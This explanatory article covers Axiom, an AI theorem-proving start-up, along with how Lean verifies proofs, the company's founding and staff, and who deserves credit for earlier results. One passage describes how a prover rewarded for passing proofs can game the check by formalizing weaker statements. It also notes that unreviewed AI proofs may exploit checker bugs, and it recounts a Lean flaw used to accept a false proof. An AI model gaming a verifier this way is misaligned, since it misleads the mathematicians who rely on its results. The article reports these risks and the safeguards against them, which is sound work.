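# Axiom, the AI Mathematics Company of Carina Hong and Ken Ono

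## Axiom in outline, and how a computer checks a proof

Axiom, also called Axiom Math, is a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI to state and prove theorems in a form a computer can check. Carina Hong, its chief executive, founded it in March 2025, according to *Building math AI startup* (Ngo, 2025). Its best-known mathematician is Ken Ono, a number theorist on leave from the University of Virginia who once taught Hong. His job title, "founding mathematician", does not mean that he founded the company. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono says that he cannot write the code and that he helps the engineers understand how mathematicians work.

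The company's main system, AxiomProver, takes a problem in ordinary mathematical language and returns the problem and a proof, both written as code. In February 2026 Axiom announced that AxiomProver had solved four open research problems. One was Fel's conjecture, a formula about certain sets of whole numbers. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (Chen, Cummins et al., 2026) calls the argument "fully formalized" and says that AxiomProver produced it automatically. Another of the four results turned out to repeat a theorem from 1947. The trade press was less cautious than the papers, and one article was titled *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* (Harvey, 2026). Judging these claims requires some understanding of how a computer checks a proof and what it leaves unchecked.

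### Referees and kernels

When a mathematician submits a paper, the journal's editor sends it to referees, specialists who read the argument and try to check that each step follows. A published proof skips steps that the author expects a specialist to fill in, and it relies on earlier papers that the referee mostly takes on trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" because mathematicians can't personally verify every result their work needs, and so rely on people they know and journals they trust.

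The arrangement works less well when a proof is very long or very new. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Thomas Hales wanted to convince others that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that a theorem of his own was correct. Both turned to formal proof, which is written in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Johan Commelin led the team that checked Scholze's theorem, which needed only minor corrections. According to the Lean project's talk slides (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof, which a referee could not be expected to do.

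Commelin's team worked in Lean, the language AxiomProver also writes in. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that code is correct. Lean's kernel is a small core program that accepts or rejects a proof and, according to Lean's reference manual, does nothing else. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof. *Lecture 14*, notes from an MIT course (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), gives this as the reason Lean suits AI, since the kernel has to be trustworthy but the source of the proof does not.

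A kernel does only part of a referee's job, though. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, points out in the Simons Foundation article that a journal judges both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify a trivial result such as 17 + 18 = 35 or a theorem that someone else has already proved.

### A theorem in Lean

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

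```lean
theorem sum_positive (a b : Nat) (h : 0 < a) : 0 < a + b := by
  omega
```

The first line is the formal statement, the claim written in Lean. The name `sum_positive` is followed by `(a b : Nat)`, which introduces any two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The hypothesis, `(h : 0 < a)`, assumes that `a` is greater than zero and labels that assumption `h`. The conclusion, between the last colon and `:=`, is that `a + b` is greater than zero. Everything after `:=` is the proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* suggests that a programmer can read the whole theorem as a function, with the hypotheses as its inputs, the conclusion as its output type and the proof as its body.

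The proof here is the single word `omega`. It names a tactic, a small program that searches for a proof, in this case by routine arithmetic. The kernel checks any proof the tactic finds, so a bug in `omega` could make it fail but could not get a false theorem accepted. Without the hypothesis `h`, the tactic fails, as it should, because the conclusion is false when `a` and `b` are both zero.

A proof can also have a gap. The word `sorry` can replace `omega` or any other proof, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. Mathematicians routinely use it to outline a long argument and fill in the pieces later. But `sorry` also works on false statements, and overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* uses it to "prove" that 2 = 3. The tutorial then gets the same result by declaring 2 = 3 as an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given.

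So a careful reader has Lean list the axioms a theorem rests on. Lean's reference manual names three standard ones that are harmless. If `sorryAx` is on the list, there is a gap in the theorem's proof or in something it depends on. A gap in an earlier lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a bigger one) is easy to miss, because the editor still shows blue check marks.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms is worth reading. The security firm had found a flaw in a Lean function that extracts pieces of text. Given an extremely distant position, the function should by definition return nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire text. These two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean showed check marks for the resulting "proof". The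 kernel worked correctly, but the "proof" used an option that runs a calculation in compiled code and accepts the result as an extra axiom, which appeared on the list. Lean's developers fixed the flaw completely within five days.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug in the kernel, the kind that could let a false theorem through. The usual remedy is to check a proof with more than one kernel. Lean now ships with a tool for this and several kernels, some of them written independently of the official one. A false proof would then pass only if a bug affected all of them. That could happen, but it is a much smaller worry than the risk that a tired referee misses a step.

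### Mathlib, and what it lacks

Almost everyone who writes a formal proof starts from existing definitions and theorems. Mathlib is the shared library of those already written in Lean. It has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's page on the library, and an undated count in the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor, writing as a user with papers to check, names the library as the main reason for choosing Lean (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026).

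The contents of the library also limit what people can readily formalize. Nobody can state a conjecture about a special kind of surface in Lean until somebody has defined that surface in code, and the definition is of little use until somebody has also proved the basic facts that a paper would cite in half a line. If Mathlib has none of this, a person who wants to formalize a ten-page paper may first have to formalize a textbook's worth of background.

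Chen and colleagues write that Axiom chose Fel's conjecture because they believed it was within reach of Mathlib, so gaps in the library would not block the work. The conjecture is about numerical semigroups, which can be pictured as the totals payable with coins of fixed values. With coins of 3 and 5, one can pay every whole amount except 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel's formula involves the "degrees of syzygies" of such a set, numbers that algebraists normally extract from an elaborate structure called a minimal free resolution. Chen and colleagues instead get the numbers they need from the exponents of a polynomial. For coins of 3 and 5, the polynomial is 1 − z¹⁵, and the number is 15. They concede that this definition is "somewhat ad hoc", but it is enough for the theorem and reduces the problem to polynomials and sums. Choosing such a problem was sensible for a first test, but the result is evidence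 about problems that can be stated with what the library already contains, and rather weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics.

It is now less clear how much this limit matters. Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch the start-up Math Inc, said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* that many areas still lacked the building blocks. But by November 2026, Axiom Math's home page listed formalizations of Faltings' theorem and the minimal model program, both of which need a great deal of algebraic geometry. A missing definition now looks more like extra work than a barrier, at least for a company with AI systems to write it.

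### Whether the formal statement is faithful

AxiomProver depends on autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into Lean. For a later paper, *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), the authors wrote their statements in ordinary language, and AxiomProver translated them into Lean and built the proofs. It outputs two files, one with the formal statement and the definitions it needs, the other with the proof. The appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) explains that a reader can check them by pasting both into AXLE, Axiom's public checking service, which confirms that the second file proves the statement in the first without altering any definitions.

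That guards against one kind of cheating. But AxiomProver wrote both files, so their agreement is no evidence that the first file means what the mathematicians asked. A formal statement that does mean this is called faithful. No kernel can test for faithfulness, because the mathematicians' intention is not part of its input. According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

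A small example shows how badly a statement can go wrong while every check passes:

```lean
theorem nonsense (a : Nat) (h : a < 0) : 2 = 3 := by
  omega
```

The proof contains no `sorry` and no suspicious axiom, and the kernel is right to accept it. No natural number is less than zero, so the hypothesis can never hold, and a theorem with an impossible hypothesis is true whatever its conclusion. The impossible hypothesis is easy to spot here, but when the hypotheses run to twenty lines and refer to definitions in other files, two of them may contradict each other without anyone noticing.

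In practice, the more common fault seems to be a statement that is true and useful but falls short of the advertised one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. According to a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code in these papers covered the main theorem, though a reader in a hurry could easily have assumed it did.

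Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement. This is far less work than refereeing, because the reader can skip the proof, however long and ugly it is. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, by Trail of Bits' figure, but the theorem fits on one line and uses only whole-number arithmetic. A statement that draws on deep definitions, as one about surfaces would, takes more work because the reader has to check those too. The reader must also be fluent in Lean, which people write for a type-checker and not as an explanation, as *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), another of Axiom's February papers, remarks.

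### Why this became practical around 2024 and 2025

Proof checkers existed for decades before Axiom, but most mathematicians ignored them because translating a proof by hand could take months or years. Large language models, AI models trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, reduced that work because they had learned to write code, and a Lean proof is code. In TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), Hong attributes this change to better reasoning in these models, the rise of languages such as Lean, and advances in code generation. Hong says the main obstacle is that there is far less formal mathematics than ordinary code for the models to learn from.

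The checker helps with that shortage. A model writes many attempts at a proof, and the kernel rejects the ones that fail. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed, and the accepted proofs become new training data. Human graders are slow and may be persuaded by a fluent argument with a gap in it, but fluency has no effect on the kernel. The early landmark was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* describes Lean's role in AlphaProof as the scaffolding for a game that AI could play. Axiom uses a similar method. *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026) reports that the checking service had handled millions of requests inside the company, some of them to train its models.

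The signal covers only the proof, not the statement. If a system writes its own formal statements and is rewarded when a proof passes, the easiest way to succeed is to write easier statements. *AIProver* (2026) describes another autoformalization system, whose instructions to the model rule out any statement that is provable but weakened, evidently to prevent this. Lean's manual goes further and classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", its category for code that may exploit bugs or mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

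By late 2026 the technique had spread well beyond specialist companies. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians with long experience of Lean call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Taylor offers instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify their own papers. In Axiom's first year the field was smaller, and two other start-ups had much the same plan. Harmonic, whose backers include the Robinhood founder Vlad Tenev, also builds AI that proves theorems in Lean, and it reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Math Inc, which Poiroux and others launched in the late summer of 2025, built a system called Gauss. It turned a paper by Maryna Viazovska and colleagues on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, using only the paper itself.

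## Who founded Axiom, and when

Carina Hong was still a student when she started Axiom. She had trained as a pure mathematician, and in 2021 she still hoped for an academic career. Vlad Tenev, by contrast, was already running the share-trading company Robinhood when he co-founded Harmonic in 2023.

### From Guangzhou to Stanford

Carina Letong Hong comes from Guangzhou in southern China. ifeng's *Claude攻克黎曼猜想9天后，中国00后女生创办的AI公司再获新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives her year of birth as 2001 and her school as the high school affiliated with South China Normal University. She taught herself English to read advanced mathematics textbooks and was one of only four girls on her province's Olympiad team, according to Ngo's *Who is Carina Hong, the 24-year-old Stanford dropout drawing Big Tech talent* (2025). But she came to prefer research to contests. She told The Wall Street Journal that Olympiad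 problems give a steady supply of small rewards, while research is mostly "pain and suffering", which she said she likes.

At MIT she studied mathematics and physics. She took more than 20 graduate courses and planned to finish in three years, according to MIT's *Carina Letong Hong named a 2022 Rhodes Scholar for China*. She graduated in 2022. Her undergraduate work led to nine papers in peer-reviewed journals, while many mathematics students publish nothing before graduate school. TWIML's speaker biography, *Carina Hong*, lists the papers' fields as number theory, combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things), theoretical computer science and probability. This work involved proving theorems by hand, and her work in machine learning came later.

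She won the 2023 Morgan Prize for the papers. Three American mathematical societies jointly award the prize to an undergraduate for research. MIT's *Carina Hong ’22 Honored With Morgan Prize* (2022) reports that she received it for her work in combinatorics, number theory and probability, which had settled several conjectures. Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Carina Hong*, on the site of a Stanford scholarship programme, calls it the highest honour for an undergraduate mathematician in North America. The TWIML biography says "in the world", which is inaccurate because only students at colleges in the United States, Canada and Mexico can win it.

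Hong knew Ken Ono from this period. In *Former UVA REU student receives 2023 AMS-MAA-SIAM Morgan Prize* (2022), the University of Virginia congratulates her as a past participant in its Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU), a type of American summer programme in which students from many colleges work on research problems under a professor's guidance. Ono ran the one at Virginia, so when he calls Hong "one of my former students" in Physics Today, he means a summer research student. She never took a degree at Virginia, and the undergraduate advisers she thanks by name in MIT's notice are Pavel Etingof, Scott Sheffield and Henry Cohn. Hong describes Ono as a mentor in her interview with Thought Economics, and one of Axiom's investors counts her among ten Morgan Prize winners whom Ono mentored.

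In November 2021 Hong won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for graduate study at Oxford. According to MIT's announcement, she planned to study mathematics there and hoped to spend her life "solving conjectures and building communities". She was working towards a research master's degree with Ben Green, a mathematician best known for work on patterns in the prime numbers, when the University of Oxford congratulated her on the Morgan Prize. However, the degree she finished was in neuroscience. According to the Rhodes Trust's *Carina Hong*, she did deep learning research for it at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London, and both her dissertations earned distinctions. Most short biographies leave out this change of subject, but the research is the earliest AI work in her record.

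Hong moved to Stanford in 2024, on a Knight-Hennessy scholarship, for a joint programme that would have given her a doctorate in mathematics and a law degree. At the law school she gave legal aid to low-paid workers. The usual story of how she came to start a company begins off campus.

### The coffee shop, and the date of founding

Hong met Shubho Sengupta, an AI researcher at Meta, by chance at a coffee shop near Stanford where she spent her weekends studying. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) repeats Hong's account to Forbes that they talked for hours about the overlap between AI and mathematics and about a model that could specialize in mathematics. The published accounts don't date the meeting. If Hong was already at Stanford and the conversation led to the company, it probably took place between autumn 2024 and spring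 2025.

Ngo dates the founding to March 2025, both in this profile and in the article on building a mathematics start-up. Both come from one reporter writing some months afterwards, so the date could use support from other sources. The Information published the first news report on the company in early June 2025, quoting an April interview in which Hong was already explaining what "we want to build at Axiom". The company therefore had a name and a plan by April at the latest, which fits a March founding well. Menlo Ventures, an investor, also gives 2025 as the founding year on its website.

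What happened in March is less clear. Hong may have registered a company then, or she may just have started working on the idea in earnest. Axiom's legal name is Axiom Quant Inc., according to SiliconANGLE, and its certificate of incorporation would show the day it was legally formed. March 2025 is the best available founding date, but it is only accurate to within about a month.

The Information reported that in early June Hong had no product and was still negotiating with investors, and that it wasn't clear which AI researchers she had recruited. Axiom's first office had a plastic folding table and a friend's spare couch. Menlo Ventures, an investor, says in *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026) that Axiom "started operating in July 2025", which probably means that people began working there full-time around then.

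Axiom appears to have worked faster if its start is dated to July rather than March. Menlo Ventures writes that the company achieved its results "in under seven months", and those results include one of the problems announced in February 2026. Counting from March, the figure would be about eleven months. Menlo Ventures had invested in Axiom, so it had reason to prefer the shorter figure. July is a reasonable starting point for timing the engineering, because so little existed in June, but a comparison with Axiom's rivals is fair only if their times are also counted from when their staff arrived.

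### Leaving Stanford

Hong seems to have founded Axiom while she was still a student at Stanford. According to Ngo, she dropped out as soon as the seed round closed that summer. Ngo adds that while weighing the decision on a morning run, Hong remembered advice from Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip company AMD, to run towards the hardest problems. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard and many profiles instead report that Hong left Stanford to found the company.

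Menlo Ventures says that Hong left in her first year. In early June, before the round closed, The Information described her as a doctoral student, so if both accounts are right, she left around the end of that academic year. Some biographies, including TWIML's and the Rhodes Trust's, still list her as a Stanford student, probably because nobody has updated them.

Hong's departure was less of a gamble than the word "dropout" suggests. She already had degrees from MIT and Oxford, and by the time she gave up her place she had investors' money to pay herself and others. The riskier period was the spring, when she was trying to raise money with a plan, her own mathematical record, and little management experience. In the Thought Economics interview, she says that her background is as an individual researcher and that she is learning to run a company mostly by trial and error.

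### The public launch

Axiom came out of stealth, the period when a start-up works without publicity, on 30 September 2025. That day its lead investor, B Capital, published *Toward Mathematical Superintelligence* (Girma and Erlich, 2025), which explained the investment and directed readers to a Forbes profile "out today". Some accounts put the launch in October, presumably because SiliconANGLE wrote on 2 October that the company had "stepped out from the shadows today". B Capital's post is the better evidence, since the firm was a party to the announcement and SiliconANGLE was repeating parts of the Forbes interview. The Information had already published the company's name, its plan and its likely lead investor almost four months before the launch.

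The introduction to the Thought Economics interview says that Axiom launched out of stealth in 2024 with $64 million in seed funding. It is describing the 2025 round, which had the same amount and lead investor and was still open in June of that year. The 2024 date is almost certainly a mistake, and it is not evidence that Axiom existed that year, when Hong was only beginning at Stanford.

### One founder or two

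"Founder" is a looser word than "director" or "shareholder". In start-ups, it usually means someone who started the company, and "co-founder" means one of several people who did so together. The law defines neither term, so the people involved agree on who has the title. The certificate of incorporation would not settle the question, because the person who signs it is often a lawyer.

Most sources name Hong alone as the founder. Menlo Ventures' investments page lists her as Axiom's "Founder & CEO" and shows no one else under leadership. The same page lists two co-founders for an unrelated company, Crosswise, so Menlo Ventures does use the title where it thinks it applies, but it does not give it to Sengupta. WeAreDevelopers' *Carina Hong*, a conference biography from 2026, also calls her the founder, and ifeng was still doing so at the end of November 2026. These descriptions are hardly independent,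 since investors and conferences tend to use whatever wording a company gives them. But their agreement is still useful, because who counts as a founder depends largely on whom the company itself recognizes.

Only SiliconANGLE states that Hong and Sengupta founded Axiom, and it calls them "the co-founders". It seems to base this on the coffee-shop story, which in its version ends with the two deciding to build the model they had been discussing. Ngo's version ends instead by saying that Sengupta "would later join Axiom as its first member". Girma and Erlich, who should have known the arrangements because their firm had just negotiated the investment, introduce Sengupta as chief technology officer and part of a team that Hong assembled.

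On the available evidence, Hong is Axiom's sole founder and Sengupta is the first person she hired. Hong was the one talking to investors in the spring of 2025, when reporters could not yet name a single recruit. SiliconANGLE's version has some support. If the idea for the company came out of long conversations between the two, both contributed to it, and many start-ups give the title of co-founder to the first senior engineer who joins. A record showing that Sengupta was a partner in the company from its first day would change this conclusion.

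### Founding team and founding mathematician

The adjective "founding" has a much weaker meaning than "founder". Girma and Erlich praise the "founding team" that Hong put together, naming Sengupta and two other researchers, François Charton and Hugh Leather. *Why We Invested in Axiom*, by Madrona, another seed investor, uses the same phrase for the same people and calls Charton "a founding member of technical staff". "Member of technical staff" is a common job title for researchers and engineers at AI companies, and adding "founding" means only that the person joined early. Madrona calls only Hong a founder.

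Ono's title, founding mathematician, uses "founding" even more loosely. He was not there when Axiom started, and the word is best read as meaning that he is the first to hold the post. His CV says he started the job in December 2025. The Standard reports the same month and adds that he was the company's fifteenth employee. By then Axiom was about nine months old. It had closed its seed round in the summer and launched publicly in September, and the two seed investors' posts do not mention him among the people they were backing. The company was still small when he joined. Ngo counted 17 employees in late December, and Menlo Ventures counted more than 30 by the following March.

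The post is senior. Ono's CV describes it as leading the company's mathematics, "ensuring rigor and guiding long-term direction". No one seems to have tried to pass him off as a founder. Menlo Ventures correctly captions a photograph of the pair "Axiom Founder Carina Hong and Founding Mathematician Ken Ono", though a reader who doesn't know how start-ups hand out titles could easily think both founded the company. The press has mostly distinguished the two roles as well. Linh (2026), for instance, writes in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* that he joined a start-up "founded by his former student".

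Hong runs Axiom's business and Ono leads its mathematics, so "the company of Hong and Ono" is a fair description of its public face. But it does not follow that they started it together or own it together. Axiom is private, and the published accounts of its founding and funding do not give the division of its shares. The phrase also leaves out Sengupta, who was in the coffee shop before the company existed and has a much better claim than Ono to have helped found it.

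## The team and the work its members brought with them

The author lists of Axiom's papers are the best guide to who worked there in early 2026. *Almost all primes are partially regular*, dated 3 February, has 21 authors, all with Axiom e-mail addresses, and marks each author's role. Hong, who publishes as Letong Hong, and Sengupta are the principal investigators, the people who lead a research project and answer for it. Sixteen people are engineering contributors, and five are mathematical contributors: Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Seewoo Lee, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang. Lau and Zhang have both roles, so only three of the 21 worked purely as mathematicians, and most of the team were engineers.

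*Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 21 names and roles. The names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in mathematics, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. The authors credit AxiomProver with the proof and say they wrote the readable version themselves, using the Lean code as a reference. The mathematicians among them presumably did that writing.

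Axiom credited another of the four results differently. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has only five authors. Four are Axiom's Evan Chen, Lau, Ono and Zhang, and the fifth is Dawei Chen, an outside mathematician who had helped to pose the conjecture and brought it to Ono at a conference. The acknowledgements in the July 2026 version name the engineers, including Hong and Sengupta as principal investigators. This is closer to normal practice in pure mathematics, where building the software does not usually make someone an author. The lists of 21 authors are therefore a better record of the company's staff than of who worked on a particular theorem.

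Axiom had at least 22 people by then, counting François Charton, who worked there but is not on the lists. Before the public launch in September 2025, Hong put the staff at about 10 in a message to the Lean community's online forum. That number had roughly tripled by the following March.

### Recruiting from Meta

Many of the early staff came from FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory. Others came from Meta's generative AI team and from Google Brain, which is now part of Google DeepMind. Ngo quotes Hong as saying that she focused some of her early recruiting on FAIR because its people "consistently deliver amazing research work". Sengupta, her first hire, had spent eight years there.

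Hong mostly credits the difficulty of the problem with persuading people to join. Some recruits told her mathematical superintelligence would be their legacy. In her interview with Thought Economics, she says that nobody wants to work on something easy, and that visitors to the office find reading groups and full whiteboards, much as in a university department. She also says she tries to hire people who are better than she is.

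The forum message was more practical, offering "top-of-market cash and equity packages" to mathematicians expert in Lean, software engineers and machine-learning researchers for internships or full-time jobs. Hong is the source for nearly everything known about why people joined, and a chief executive has reason to talk about the mission more than the pay. The mission and the pay probably both mattered. A small company with a large seed round could offer researchers a good salary, a share in the business and a single problem to work on.

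### What the main recruits had done

According to Menlo Ventures, Sengupta wrote basic software libraries for graphics chips at Nvidia, then led large computing projects at Meta. SiliconANGLE adds that he helped develop Llama, Meta's family of large language models. Hong told Thought Economics that the team includes lead authors of an open-source version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. She was probably referring to Sengupta, who co-authored the paper on OpenGo, a program from FAIR that learned the game by playing against itself. That work is relevant to Axiom because the rules of Go determine the winner without a human judge, much as Lean's kernel determines whether a proof is correct.

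Hugh Leather, also from FAIR, worked on machine learning for compilers. A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions for a particular machine, and a good one makes the program faster without changing what it does. Leather was also early to use deep learning to generate code. His background is less obviously suited to mathematics than Charton's, but it fits a company that treats proofs as programs. Hong describes English as a high-level language and Lean as a low-level one, and wants to translate ideas in both directions.

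Aram Markosyan led research on safety and fairness at FAIR, according to VnExpress's *Who is Carina Hong*. That work is not directly related to theorem proving. The February papers list Markosyan as an engineering contributor.

Among the mathematicians, Ono had by far the longest career, with decades of university teaching. Evan Chen is best known for coaching students for mathematics contests and for a textbook on Olympiad geometry. Lau, Lee and Zhang had all contributed to Mathlib. Hong's forum message had asked for people like them, who could both follow a research argument and read a long formal statement closely enough to notice when it is wrong.

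Charton had the longest record in AI for mathematics. In 2019 he and Guillaume Lample trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to do symbolic integration, which means finding a formula with a given derivative. Hong says it did better than Mathematica, a standard commercial program. Menlo Ventures calls Charton "the first person to apply transformers to mathematics", which leaves out Lample. Two later results came to be described as Axiom's.

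### PatternBoost and the 30-year-old conjecture

In *PatternBoost*, Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to search for mathematical objects that are as large or as small as some rule allows. They explain it with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. The problem is to find the largest number of edges one can draw between 20 vertices without making a triangle. The answer has long been known to be 100, which one gets by splitting the vertices into two groups of ten and joining each vertex to all ten in the other group. PatternBoost finds this solution without any hint about the two groups.

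1. A simple program starts with 20 vertices and no edges, and adds edges at random until any further edge would make a triangle. Charton and colleagues ran it 40,000 times. The most common result was about 66 edges, and the best two runs reached 99.
2. They kept the best quarter of these graphs, wrote each one as a string of symbols and trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in a string, as a language model predicts the next word.
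3. The transformer then produced 100,000 new strings. Only 37,000 had the right length to describe a graph on 20 vertices.
4. The simple program repaired each of these graphs, deleting edges until no triangles remained and then adding random edges for as long as it could. This time 46 of them reached the maximum of 100.
5. The best graphs became the next training set. After five more rounds, the transformer was producing almost nothing but graphs with the two-group structure.

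Neither half of the method works well alone. The simple program usually stops at around 66 edges, and when Charton and colleagues used the transformer without repairs, the best graph after fifty rounds had 48. The transformer seems to learn the overall shape of a good graph but make small mistakes that the simple program can fix.

The conjecture that PatternBoost refuted is about cubes. An ordinary cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, and one can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps. This remains true after removing three well-chosen edges. Mathematicians wanted to know how many edges a cube in *d* dimensions can lose before some pair of corners is more than *d* steps apart. One known construction picks two opposite corners and gives every other corner one edge leading towards each of them. It can be done with

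2^*d* + C(*d*, ⌊*d*/2⌋) − 2

edges, where C(*d*, ⌊*d*/2⌋) is the number of ways to choose half of *d* things, rounding down. In six dimensions this is 64 + 20 − 2 = 82 edges, out of the cube's 192. Graham conjectured that no construction could use fewer.

PatternBoost found one with 81 edges, which refutes the conjecture. Some of its corners have edges leading in only one of the two directions, so it breaks the pattern the earlier construction relied on. The counterexample is easy to check because Charton and colleagues printed the full list of edges, and a short program can confirm that every pair of the 64 corners is at most six steps apart. In five dimensions they found nothing better than the old construction, and they don't know how few edges are needed in much higher dimensions.

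The method is useful, but it works better on some problems than others. On another problem, about grids of zeros and ones, PatternBoost narrowly lost to a specialized search program that the team had spent two weeks writing by hand to compete with it. PatternBoost finds examples but cannot prove that a construction is the best possible, whereas AxiomProver writes proofs.

### Lyapunov functions and the 130-year-old problem

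The other result is about stability. A dynamical system is a rule for how some quantities change over time, such as the positions of planets or the number of infected people in an epidemic. An equilibrium is stable if the system stays close to it whenever it starts close enough. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that one can prove stability by finding a suitable function, now called a Lyapunov function. It must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction illustrates the idea.

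For a very simple system, the function is easy to guess. If two quantities *x* and *y* shrink towards zero with *x*′ = −*x* and *y*′ = −*y*, where the prime means the rate of change, one can use *V* = *x*² + *y*². Its rate of change is 2*xx*′ + 2*yy*′ = −2*x*² − 2*y*², which is never positive, so the system is stable. For most systems, nobody knows how to find such a function, or even how to tell whether one exists.

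This makes it hard to train a model, which needs many examples of systems with their Lyapunov functions. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) produced these examples by generating a random function *V* with the right shape, then building a system for it. The gradient of *V* at each point is the direction in which *V* increases fastest. Motion at right angles to the gradient leaves *V* unchanged, and motion against it makes *V* smaller. They combined random amounts of both kinds of motion, so *V* could never increase and was therefore a Lyapunov function for the resulting system.

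If the system only ever moved straight down the gradient, a model could recover *V* by integration, which is a much easier problem. So the sideways motion has to be varied, and the last step is to simplify the formulas until no obvious trace of *V* remains. Alfarano and colleagues compare this to writing an exercise about the roots of a polynomial. The teacher can start from (*X* − 3)(*X* − 5)(*X* − 7), but has to multiply it out so that the student can't read off the answers.

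They then trained a transformer to translate systems into Lyapunov functions and checked its guesses with separate software. On new problems built in the same backward way, it was right 99% of the time. On a harder test, with systems that the team had generated first and solved afterwards using existing methods, it was right 73% of the time, which suggests that it had learned more than how to undo the construction. Adding 300 easier examples to the million in the training set raised the score on the harder test to 83%.

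Success rates were lower on random systems, the test that matters for new mathematics. On polynomial systems with up to five equations, the best model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, against 2.1% for the best existing tool. On systems that included functions such as sines and exponentials, it found one for 12.7%. Most random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so these rates understate how often the model succeeds when one exists, but nobody knows how many it missed. The systems were also small, and for the non-polynomial ones the strictest check covered only a region around the equilibrium.

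Alfarano and colleagues produced a good method of guessing, with answers that can often be checked. They did not find a general procedure for Lyapunov's problem, and they say in their introduction that none is known. But they are partly to blame for the confusion, because they write near the end of the paper that models can be trained "to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics", which is easy to read as a claim that the problem has been solved.

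### Whether Axiom solved it

On 30 December 2025, in the description of its podcast *This 24-Year-Old Raised $64M to Build an AI* (2025), The Neuron credited Hong's "team" with solving a 130-year-old problem and disproving a 30-year-old conjecture. A day later, Harvey (2025) credited both results to "her startup Axiom Math" in *Meet the 24-Year-Old Who Raised $64M to Build an AI Mathematician*. The two reports are not independent, because Harvey is The Neuron's lead writer and the article first ran in its newsletter.

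Axiom could not have produced either paper, because it was founded in March 2025. Alfarano and colleagues published in October 2024, and Charton and colleagues published *PatternBoost* on 4 November. Both papers list Charton's employers as FAIR and the École des Ponts, an engineering school in France. His coauthors on the first paper were Alberto Alfarano, also at FAIR, and Amaury Hayat, also at the École des Ponts. His coauthors on *PatternBoost* were Jordan Ellenberg at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Adam Zsolt Wagner at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Geordie Williamson at the University of Sydney. Hong, then a student at Stanford, is not an author of either paper.

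The word "solved" is also wrong, at least for the older problem. Harvey adds that it "stumped Poincaré, Newton, and Lagrange", but Newton and Lagrange died long before 1892, so Lyapunov functions can't have stumped them. They worked on the broader question of stability, including the stability of three bodies moving under gravity, which the 2024 paper cites as a famous example but does not settle. The claim about the graph conjecture is much more accurate. That conjecture was refuted, but by Charton and three university mathematicians.

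Axiom's own wording probably encouraged the mistake. *Attacking Hard Open Problems*, a blog post from its "Mathematical Discovery Team", says "We developed PatternBoost" and "We applied this to a 130-year-old challenge" without mentioning Meta, the universities or the dates. The company also introduces its founding team with the line "We were among the first to apply AI to compilers", which can only refer to its members' earlier careers. So "we" seems to mean the people, wherever they were working at the time. Researchers often talk like this when they change jobs, but most readers of a company's website will take "we" to mean the company.

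Axiom was misleading only about the credit. The post says that no general method exists for finding Lyapunov functions and claims only to have found new ones at a better rate than earlier tools. The press got both the credit and the result wrong.

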